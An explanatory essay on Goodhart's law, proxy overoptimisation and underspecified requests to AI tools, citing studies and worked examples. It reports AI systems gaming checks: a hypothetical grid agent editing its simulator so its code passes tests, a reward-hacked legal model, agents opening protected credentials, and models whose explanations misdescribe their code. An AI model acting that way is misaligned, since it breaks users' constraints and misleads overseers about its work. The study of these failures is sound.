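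The equivalent test for the firm's request would be to remove tutorials and code that report accuracy for this kind of problem from the training data, retrain the model, and count how often it still returned something like Model A. None of these studies ran such a test for a choice of metric. It is reasonable to infer from how pretraining works that models learn to favour accuracy because it is common in their training text, but these studies don't demonstrate it directly.

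## How Goodhart's law applies to an objective nobody stated

A default objective is usually related to what the user wants. Accuracy became a standard metric partly because accurate models are often useful. Goodhart's law is that this relationship tends to weaken once the measure becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when policymakers relied on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later extended the point to measures in general, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts.

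When a user states no measure, the tool may itself turn one into a target by choosing a default. Whether Goodhart's law then applies depends largely on how hard the tool searches for work that scores well on that measure.

### Four ways a measure can fail

In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise them. The examples below are invented.

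Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure matches the goal imperfectly, so that choosing the highest scorers partly means choosing the luckiest. Suppose a manager hires the programmers with the best results on a coding test, and luck on the day varies as much as skill does. If someone scores 20 points above average, the best estimate of their skill is only 10 points above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If the measure X̂ is the true quantity X plus an independent error Z, and both are normally distributed, then:

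E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The new programmers will disappoint the manager a little. But a higher score still means higher expected skill, so the manager does better by using the test than by ignoring it.

In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range, but someone pushes it far outside that range. In a codebase where functions run from 10 to 200 lines, a team might find the shorter ones easier to maintain. An agent that minimises function length could then split the program into thousands of two-line functions that nobody can follow.

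Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but the measure does not cause the goal. Well-commented projects may have fewer bugs because careful programmers both write comments and avoid mistakes. An agent that adds a comment to every line increases the number of comments without removing any bugs.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with aims of their own games the measure. If a company pays a support contractor per closed ticket, the contractor can earn more by closing tickets without solving the problems, so that customers have to open new ones.

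As *Embedded Agency* points out, the regressional kind looks easiest to beat, because the manager can correct for it with ordinary statistics by discounting high scores. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply outside the range people have seen.

### Misreading a request on purpose

Some failures that look like Goodhart's law do not involve a measure. A landlord asks a tenant to do some weeding, and the tenant pulls up three weeds and stops. A parent tells a child to put the tablet down, and the child lays it on the table and keeps watching. The child understood the parent's clear request but chose a more convenient reading of it. The parent had not substituted a simple number for a goal that was too complicated to explain.

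Listeners always have to work out a speaker's goal from words that could mean several things. Officials in colonial Hanoi wanted rats killed and paid for rat tails. Anyone who heard the offer could tell that the officials wanted dead rats, including people who might cut off a tail and let the rat go. On this view, "bring us rat tails" is like any other request, since a determined person could also find a loophole in "kill all the rats".

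The argument implies that people who give objectives to machines may fail for a simpler reason than being unable to foresee every side effect. They may not notice that the objective they wrote differs from the one they had in mind. An engineer who reads a formula can usually guess its purpose, but a program maximises the formula without using its purpose. The argument also implies that adding exceptions does little against an agent that exploits misreadings, because each exception can have a loophole of its own. Saying "you know what I mean" can help with a person, but it has no effect on a program that maximises a fixed formula.

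Language models fall somewhere in between. They infer what people mean, but training on automatic checks can reward them for meeting the letter of a task. Silent substitution doesn't require deliberate misreading. A tool that takes "better" to mean "faster" has chosen one of several sensible readings, as a well-meaning colleague could have.

### One guess or many rounds of search

Suppose a user asks a tool to put a list of suppliers in order. The tool sorts it alphabetically, but the user wanted the suppliers they spend the most with first. Goodhart's law doesn't help explain this mismatch, because alphabetical order was never related to spending, so the tool had no relationship to weaken.

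Suppose a user asks an agent to improve a program, and the agent assumes that this means making it faster. It times the program, makes a change, keeps the new version if it runs faster, and repeats this 200 times. The first changes probably remove wasted work, which the user would welcome. Later ones may remove error checks and log messages, because these take time and the timer doesn't measure their benefit. Goodhart's law applies here even though the agent guessed the objective only once. Something similar happens in the customer example, where going from Model C to Model B raises both accuracy and value, but going on to Model A raises accuracy and eliminates the value.

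Suppose a tool produces several candidates and keeps the one that scores best on its default measure. The default has a correlation of 0.6 with the intended objective, and both are normally distributed. The table shows how the expected results change with the number of candidates, in standard deviations above an average candidate.

| Candidates tried | Winner's score on the default measure | Winner's score on the intended objective |
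|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 |

With one candidate there is no selection, so there is no gap. The gap reaches 0.62 with ten candidates and 1.30 with 1,000, so a user who trusts the tool's score becomes more overoptimistic as the search grows. More search still leaves the user better off, because this is a regressional failure with normally distributed errors. Extra search can make the work worse only if the relationship between the two measures changes as the scores rise.

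### What happens to whatever the objective omits

One reason for such a change is that resources run out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a world in which L things matter to a person but the objective names only J of them, where J is less than L. Their model has these parts:

- A state s = (s₁, …, s_L) lists how much there is of each attribute that matters.
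- The true value U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of anything is better if the rest stays the same.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. This represents limited resources. Each attribute i also has a lowest possible level, b_i.
- The proxy Ũ is continuous and strictly increasing, but it depends only on the J named attributes.
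- The system moves gradually through feasible states and, in the long run, brings Ũ as high as it can go.

The first result is that if this process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible level there. If any were higher, the system could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on a named attribute and raise the proxy further.

Suppose the program above has speed s and reliability r, which share a budget of 10 units of effort, so s + r ≤ 10. The agent raises only speed. The table shows two possible versions of the true value.

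| Speed s | Reliability r | √s + √r | ln s + ln r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3.65 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | Falls without limit as r approaches 0 |

The first three units of speed come from unused budget, so they don't reduce reliability. Each unit after that lowers reliability by one unit. Both versions of the value peak at s = 5 and end below their starting points, while the agent's own measure improves at every step.

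The versions differ in how low the value can fall. With square roots, the value is still 3.16 when reliability is zero. With logarithms, each tenfold cut in reliability subtracts about 2.30, so the value can fall without limit. The square-root version might suit a prototype, where crashes are only a nuisance, while the logarithmic version is closer to a payment system, where speed is useless if the payments don't arrive.

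Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem tells these cases apart in general. Its condition is that for every number u, the set

{s ∈ ℝ^L : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. In other words, nobody can keep changing the world in any direction without eventually reaching a state that is either unaffordable or worth less than u. They prove that this condition holds if and only if the following is true. For any u, any proxy of the kind described and any unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that if b_k is below B, optimisation is "u-costly". This means that the true value is certain to fall to u or lower in the long run. If the proxy converges to its highest level, the true value stays there in the limit. If the proxy only keeps returning towards that level, the true value may recover in between.

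The proof that compactness leads to harm goes like this:

1. Consider all the feasible states that are worth at least u. Because the set is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score.
2. Starting from that state, take a little away from the unmentioned attribute k and give it to a named attribute. This is possible as long as k's lowest level is far enough down.
3. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth at least u. It must therefore be worth less than u.
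4. A system that pushes the proxy as high as it can go will eventually pass the best score from step 1, and from then on the same reasoning applies to it.

Conversely, they show that if the set is not compact for some u, there is a proxy and a path along which the true value keeps returning to u or higher.

The theorem requires U to be defined for all real numbers, so the logarithmic example needs a change of variables. Setting x = ln s and y = ln r gives U = x + y, and the budget becomes e^x + e^y ≤ 10. Neither x nor y can exceed ln 10, which is about 2.30. If their sum is at least u, neither can be lower than u − 2.30. The set of points within the budget where U is at least u is therefore bounded, and the theorem applies. The value can fall to −2.30, for example, if reliability can drop to 0.01. The theorem does not cover the square-root example because its value can never go below zero.

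The same paper describes ways to avoid the loss. One is to require the system to leave unmentioned attributes as they are. Then r stays at 5, and speed stops at 5 because the budget has run out, which happens to be the best state available. Another is to choose the named attributes well and reconsider them often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the value it adds per unit of resources. In the logarithmic example, speed starts with a sensitivity of 0.5 and reliability with 0.2, so speed is the right attribute to name. At s = 5 both are 0.2, so there is no longer a reason to prefer speed.

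They prove that if the proxy names the J most sensitive attributes and the system does not waste resources, small enough improvements in the proxy also improve the true value. The proof also makes some standard assumptions about the shapes of U and C. The assumption about waste is necessary because a system that could destroy a lot of reliability for a tiny gain in speed would do harm straight away. In that worst case, the only safe choice is to switch the system off immediately.

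### Harm without a bottomless loss

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. First, it does not guarantee any actual harm, because the theorem only covers cases where an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. If the program had started at s = 1 and r = 1, pushing speed to its limit would have left the user better off, raising the square-root value from 2 to 3.16. Second, compactness excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. The square-root example has such a limit, and the user still loses from its original starting point.

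Neth proposes two replacement conditions, which both build on the result that unmentioned attributes end up at their lowest level:

- Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never leads to the best state.
- Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing.

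The square-root example meets both conditions when it starts at s = 2 and r = 5. The best state is s = 5 and r = 5, where reliability is above zero. No state without reliability is worth more than 3.16, less than the starting value of 3.65. If the example starts at s = 1 and r = 1 instead, Minimal Balance still holds but Actual Balance does not.

Actual Balance is also easier to judge, because it only requires ranking states as better or worse. A user who cannot put a number on reliability may still be sure that a fast program that never works is worse than their current one.

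Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the best achievable true value minus the true value reached by pursuing the proxy, which is 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31 here. Actual proxy loss is the true value at the start minus that same end value, or 3.65 − 3.16 = 0.49. Finding out and pursuing the true value is worthwhile if the effort is a smaller loss than the ideal proxy loss. For an AI tool, that effort may be no more than asking the user a question.

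These results describe only where a search ends if it continues long enough. They don't give the rate at which value falls, so they cannot show whether an agent that stops after 20 rounds will have passed the point where value peaks. People may also intervene before the search gets that far, for instance by rejecting a change that removes error checks.

Neth's preferred remedy, "chill optimisation", is to pursue the best available proxy and stop when things start to get worse. This requires knowing only whether the true value is rising or falling. Neth concedes that even this can be difficult, since effects may be delayed or have other causes. A silent substitution makes it harder still. The agent's timings continue to improve after s = 5, and the user may not know to watch reliability.

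### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of curve in language models in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices.

They then optimised answers against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, which has a model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. An agent does something similar when it makes many attempts and keeps the one that scores best.

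To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score R followed these curves, where α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy:

R_bon(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

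In the best-of-n curve, the gold score rises until d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For best-of-n, d is the square root of the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives d = 2.43 for 1,000 answers and d = 3.16 for 60,000. Sampling 60 times as many answers therefore increases d by only 30%, so best-of-n is a fairly gentle form of optimisation.

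Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because they would have widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, as in the table of candidates above, without making the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors followed a different distribution or other kinds of Goodhart's law applied.

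The language models were from the GPT-3 generation, and the gold standard was itself a model, so the exact curves may not describe current systems or human judgement. Later studies still found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation and related methods. Correcting for answer length did not fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback can slow overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

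*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a clear case in a model trained for legal reasoning. Across three early checkpoints, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.342 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 44% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples was 43 percentage points lower than at the start. The model's answers had become 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Someone who judged them by how much they sounded like a lawyer's would have thought the model was improving.

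Checking a proxy beforehand may not reveal how it will behave once it is optimized. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that a reward model's accuracy on familiar kinds of examples does not by itself predict the results of training against it. Partly trained reward models sometimes gave better results than fully trained ones.

How much optimisation a proxy can support also depends on how much information went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

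√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the optimised model may reach. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more divergence brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. To double the useful amount of divergence, developers have to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

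None of these experiments let a tool choose its own objective. By analogy, though, a default guessed from one short request contains very little information about the particular user, so it would support only a modest amount of search.

### Arguments for a limit on optimisation

Several theorists argue that developers should deliberately restrict how hard AI systems optimise. Part of the case rests on how often a measure is wildly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

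M = G + ξ

If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of the goal (that is, if ξ has a power-law tail thicker than G's), the law is strong, and among the top-scoring options a higher score tends to go with a worse result.

An agent that tries to speed up a program could run into this. Suppose real improvements can make the program at most three times as fast, but one change in 1,000 breaks the timer and makes the program look 100 times as fast. An agent that tries ten changes has a 1% chance of producing a version with a broken timer. With 1,000 changes the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. If the agent produces such a version, it selects it because it has the best score.

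Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply this reasoning to general-purpose AI. They distinguish a benign regime, where optimisation remains useful, from a weak one, where it becomes useless, and a strong one, where it does harm. Developers cannot write everything people want as a formula, so they cannot calculate how the discrepancy behaves or locate the breaking point in advance. They therefore need a principled limit, the paper concludes, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin. The paper is mainly about the risk that people might lose control of very capable systems, rather than the risk that a tool might spoil a single piece of work.

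The argument doesn't justify the step from not knowing the discrepancy to expecting it to be large. Maier and colleagues call the strong regime only a plausible default, and the mathematical results they rely on cover particular families of distributions. In ordinary work, people can sometimes tell that a mistake can't be very serious, as when a tool formats a document and they keep the original. They can also check the result between rounds. They still wouldn't know the breaking point beforehand, but they could expose the false speed-up by running the program once without the timer.

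*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. The paper considers objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent achieved them. In one imagined case, a coding agent maintains software for an energy grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. These changes create a risk of a catastrophic blackout.

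Their main bound is:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · d_KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy r̂ contains about the designer's true preferences r*. On the right, p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. V† is the lowest result that counts as safe. V̄ and σ̄ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises the best objective that someone could choose without knowing anything about the designer's preferences or the environment. The term d_KL compares the odds of two weighted coins, and it is large when objectives chosen this way almost always lead to bad results.

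Whether this requirement is prohibitive depends on the numbers assumed. If p is one in a million, V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. That is smaller than many photo files, although a safe objective might need far more than this minimum. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by suggesting that specifying one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

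The bound also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. This is unrealistic, since someone who hates losing data in one program will presumably hate it in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would still be enormous. But they assume that all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. If most groups contained at least one outcome the agent could reach, p would be close to 1 and the requirement would shrink.

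They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Let V₀ be the best expected result from a policy (a way of acting) chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. The agent maximises its proxy, multiplied by a pressure λ, minus a penalty for moving away from the policies that achieve V₀. For any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy containing at most that many bits and some positive λ let the agent do better than V₀. The result requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies achieving V₀ differ in quality.

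This works because the penalty keeps the agent among policies that were already the best choices in ignorance, and the proxy only has to make the better ones somewhat more likely. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and a suitable pressure exist. It does not show that a tool's default is such a proxy, or give a value for λ.

### When an imperfect measure helps

Most of this theory is compatible with using proxies in moderation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is mainly about extreme risks, cautions that the four mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce the true value. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose before it fell. Neth accepts that proxies let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. A faster program is often useful to a user who asked for a better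 one.

Spare resources make a proxy safer. If the budget for speed and reliability were 20 units instead of 10, the agent could raise speed from 2 to 15 without reducing reliability, and the square-root value would rise from 3.65 to 6.11. Even if the agent went on to put all 20 units into speed, the value would be 4.47, still above the starting value. The default that did damage under the 10-unit budget would therefore leave the user better off however long the agent continued, although asking about reliability would still have led to a better result.

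People usually trust a default metric because it has correlated with good results in the past. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats such a correlation as limited evidence because it comes from ordinary cases, not cases selected for high scores. Among programs that people write by hand, faster ones may generally be better. To find out whether that still holds after 200 rounds of search, the user would have to compare speed and reliability in the versions the agent kept.

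## Deciding what to state in the instruction

A user can prevent much of this guesswork by settling the objective before the tool starts. No request can cover everything, so the user has to work out which omissions matter. One way to do it is the following:

1. Name the decision that the work will serve.
2. List the measures that could reasonably count as success.
3. Keep the measures that would lead to different work, and drop the rest.
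4. State the metric, the constraints and, for a predictive model, the prediction target.

The steps draw on several of the studies below, none of which tested the whole sequence.

The firm that wants to know which customers will leave is deciding whom its retention team should phone each month. Possible measures include accuracy, recall, total money saved, money saved per customer and money saved per call. Total savings and savings per customer always rank the models in the same order, because the number of customers is fixed, so the firm needn't choose between them. Savings per call can rank them differently. Model B saves $2,800 with 120 calls, or about $23 a call. A model that flagged only ten customers, all of them about to leave, would save $900, or $90 a call. That model would suit a team with time for only ten calls, but otherwise the firm would be better off with B.

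Stating the costs also gives the tool a rule for whom to flag. If a customer has a probability p of leaving, a call is worth 100p − 10 dollars on average, so the firm should phone anyone whose probability is above 10%. Only 4.4% of the extra customers that Model C flags would leave, so the firm does better with Model B.

The firm may not know these figures exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. For example, Model B is the best of the original three models if reaching a leaver saves between $30 and $225.

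The prediction target needs a definition of leaving, a time limit and a statement of what happens in the meantime. The team wants to know which customers will leave if nobody phones them. Past records may not show this, since some customers may have stayed only because the firm phoned.

The original request was:

> Build a model that predicts which customers will leave.

The rewritten request might be:

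> Our retention team will use this model each month to decide which customers to phone. Predict each customer's chance of closing their account within 90 days if we do not phone them. We phoned some customers last year and persuaded some of them to stay, so train and test only on customers we did not phone. A call costs $10 and saves $100 on average if the customer was about to leave. Choose the model and the cut-off that save the most money in total, after the cost of the calls. Keep the last three months of data for testing. Leave out anyone who has opted out of contact. Use only information that we would have on the day we make the list. Do not contact customers or change their records.

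The new version doesn't specify an algorithm or a coding style, because the firm has no reason to prefer one.

### What each kind of omission does

The rewritten request contains a goal, some context and constraints. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when each of these is unclear. They adapted 48 tasks for agents, such as counting the lines in a file, setting directory permissions and scheduling a meeting. Each task had a full version and six weaker ones, in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in total.

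For every run, they checked whether the agent completed the original task and whether it obeyed the original constraints, including any that its version of the request left out. The table also gives the average number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Providers usually charge by the token.

| Version of the request | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Tokens |
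|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 138,100 |

An unclear goal lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. Part of this drop comes from the scoring. In the line-counting task, the ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, so an agent that writes a sensible paragraph fails. An agent that stops to ask also fails, because nobody replied to questions during the experiment. Agents asked for information or permission in 31.8% of the runs with a missing goal.

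Unclear context lowered completion nearly as much, by 51.3 points, and added about 66,600 tokens per run. Some of the extra tokens probably went on searching. The full version of one task, writing a sales report, named the authoritative source, while the ambiguous version referred only to "available task sources". Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the GLM-5.3 model in the Codex harness and found that it consulted irrelevant sources in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context, compared with 1.2% of runs with full instructions.

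Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. With the constraints missing, agents completed the task slightly more often than with full instructions, and every completed run broke at least one rule. In the meeting task, for instance, an agent could propose three valid times after opening a file of protected credentials. A user who checked only the proposed times would think the work had gone well. Agents asked for information or permission in only 4.9% of these runs, so users can't count on being asked about a rule they forgot.

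This experiment probably exaggerates the effect of just leaving out a rule. In the meeting task, the version without the rule also invites the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and its tool descriptions omit the full version's warning that this material contains protected information. A person with the same instructions might well have opened the files too.

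Huang and colleagues recommend stating constraints first, then the required result, then the context, but they did not test whether this helps. Under this advice, if the firm had time to write only one more sentence, it would state the opt-out rule.

A metric is part of the goal, but omitting it may have effects closer to those of omitting a constraint. The agent still has the task of producing a model, so it can finish and return something that looks complete.

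Results on full instructions were also a poor guide to results on weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best of the five models with full instructions, but came fourth and fifth on average across the six weaker versions. A company that tests tools only on carefully written requests could therefore choose the wrong tool for staff who write short ones.

### Outcomes that past decisions have changed

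The rewritten request excludes customers whom the firm phoned. This deals with a problem that Zhang and Coston tested for and call "decision dependency", in which past decisions affected the outcomes in the data.

Suppose 100 of a firm's customers complained last year. Half of customers who complain leave if nobody phones them, but only 20% leave after a call. The firm phoned 80 of the 100, and 16 of those left, along with ten of the 20 it didn't phone. Another 100 customers had contracts that were about to expire. The firm phoned none of them, and 30 left. A model trained on these records would predict a 26% risk of leaving for the complainers and 30% for the others. The firm might then stop phoning the complainers, although half of them would leave without a call.

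Let X be what the firm knows about a customer, such as whether they complained. T is 1 if the firm phoned them and 0 if it didn't. Y is the recorded outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome the customer would have had without a call. There are two averages that a model could estimate:

- E[Y | X] is the average recorded outcome for customers with features X. For the complainers, it is 26%.
- E[Y(0) | X] is the average outcome those customers would have had if nobody had phoned. For the complainers, it is 50%.

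The firm can't observe Y(0) for anyone it phoned, but it may be able to estimate the average from everyone else:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first equality requires conditional ignorability, which means that among customers with the same recorded features, the firm's choice of whom to phone must be unrelated to who would have left without a call. This would fail if staff phoned the complainers who sounded angriest but didn't record how angry they were. The second equality holds because, for customers who weren't phoned, the recorded outcome is the outcome without a call. The firm must also have left some customers of every kind uncalled. If it had phoned all 100 complainers, it would have no record of what they do without a call.

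The firm could use this formula by training only on T = 0, or by training on everyone with T as an input and then setting T to 0 when making predictions. It could also weight each customer it didn't phone by 1 divided by the probability of not getting a call, and give the others a weight of zero. Each of the 20 complainers who didn't get a call would then count five times, so together they would represent all 100.

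Zhang and Coston also tested how much guidance the 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models needed to do this. In the child-welfare task, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child. The model should predict the risk of another report within six months if the workers don't investigate. The health care task was to predict a patient's costs if they weren't enrolled in a care programme, and the employment task was to predict a jobseeker's earnings if they received no training.

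Each request described the data, showed ten sample rows and asked for Python code. Zhang and Coston used seven levels of guidance and four datasets, two of them for child welfare. They made 30 requests per model for each combination of guidance level and dataset, which gave 9,240 responses. Without running the code, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether it would estimate the right quantity. In the main check on newer models, an author's judgements matched Claude's in 104 of 105 cases.

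The table shows the percentage of responses with correct code, leaving out the second child-welfare dataset. CW, HC and EM stand for child welfare, health care and employment.

| Guidance added to the request | Older models: CW | HC | EM | Newer models: CW | HC | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| Plain description of how the decision may affect outcomes | 51 | 57 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
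| The same, with a brief mention of the target | 56 | 67 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| The same, with a fuller definition of the target | 68 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Target in mathematical notation, with the ignorability assumption | 93 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Instruction to train only on people without the intervention | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Notation, assumption and training instruction | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

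Naming the decision was not enough. Even without added guidance, the child-welfare request asked for a model to "inform future screening decisions" and mentioned that families received services after an investigation, but most newer models predicted the recorded outcome.

Besides background, the plain description included the possibility that investigating would protect children, and the rule that the model could use the screening decision in training but not when making predictions. Someone who writes such a description has to know that past decisions may have changed the outcomes, but with the newer models they wouldn't have to know how to correct for it.

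Individual models varied widely around these averages. With the plain description, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote correct code in 89 of 90 child-welfare responses, while GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in two of 90. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 24 of the newer models' 34 correct child-welfare responses without guidance, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote none. A user who doesn't know how well a model handles the problem would be safer giving the training instruction.

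Zhang and Coston did not run the wrong code, so their study doesn't show how much it would have mattered in practice. Only about 0.9% of the patients in the health care data had enrolled in the programme, so ignoring enrolment might barely change most predictions. Any effect would probably be largest among the sickest patients, who are the patients the programme is meant for.

The guidance also corrected only the problem it covered. Even the correct health care responses predicted cost, the same proxy for need that the hospital tool had used.

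### Explanations that the code does not match

Without guidance, the newer models sometimes described decision dependency but did not correct for it in their code. This happened in 40% of health care responses and 14% of employment responses, as well as in child welfare. According to the judge, 63 of the 86 mismatched child-welfare responses, all 21 in employment and 25 of the 60 in health care included a clear warning that the predictions were not for outcomes without intervention. The warning told users about the substitution, but they still had to realise that it meant the model was unsuitable.

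The mismatch is worse when the explanation wrongly describes the code as doing what the user wanted. In one child-welfare response, the code trained a model on children from both groups, but the explanation described it as predicting the risk "if a case were not screened in". For older models, Zhang and Coston counted misleading claims in 3.8% of responses without guidance and 8.1% of responses to the three plain-language prompts. The rate may have risen because those prompts gave the models wording to repeat. For newer models, the rates were 1.1% and 0.15%.

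Models that were told which method to use usually didn't state its assumptions. Nearly all models followed the instruction to train only on people without the intervention. But among responses with correct code, only 2.4% of those from older models and 21.1% of those from newer ones named any assumption behind the method. A user who specifies the method should therefore check its assumptions independently.

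Models gave inconsistent answers when asked about their own work. In a follow-up on 1,260 child-welfare responses, Zhang and Coston asked the older models how confident they were that their choice of training data avoided the problem. Models could answer "N/A" if their code did not try to avoid it. In 331 cases, a model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a confidence level when offered categories. The two questions also worded the "N/A" option differently, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

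Zhang and Coston propose guidelines for writing such requests, which they have not tested in real work. They advise users to:

- define the target in words, then give a formula for estimating it from the data;
- state the assumptions that connect the two;
- identify the columns that contain the outcome, the past decision and the information available before that decision;
- explain how the decision could have affected the outcome;
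- specify which records to use for training and why.

The rewritten customer request covers much of this, but it lacks column names, a formula and the ignorability assumption. The firm could state that assumption in a sentence such as "Assume that, among customers with the same recorded details, our choice of whom to phone was unrelated to who would have left." It should first ask the people who made the calls how they chose.

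### How much to state

Stating every requirement the user can think of may make the result worse. Yang and colleagues collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They put different subsets into prompts and checked whether the outputs met each requirement, stated or not.

In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. Developers also included requirements that models would have met anyway. Models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts even when the prompt left them out.

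A model that meets a requirement by default may stop doing so after an update. When Yang and colleagues switched to a newer version of the same model family, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one update to GPT-4o, its outputs were 48% less likely to be easy to skim. This matters most to a company that uses the same prompt for months, and less to someone with a single task, who can read the result.

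Models meet each requirement less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. When a prompt contained one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. If failures were independent, only about 5% of GPT-4o's outputs would meet all 19. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models also missed others that had no obvious conflict.

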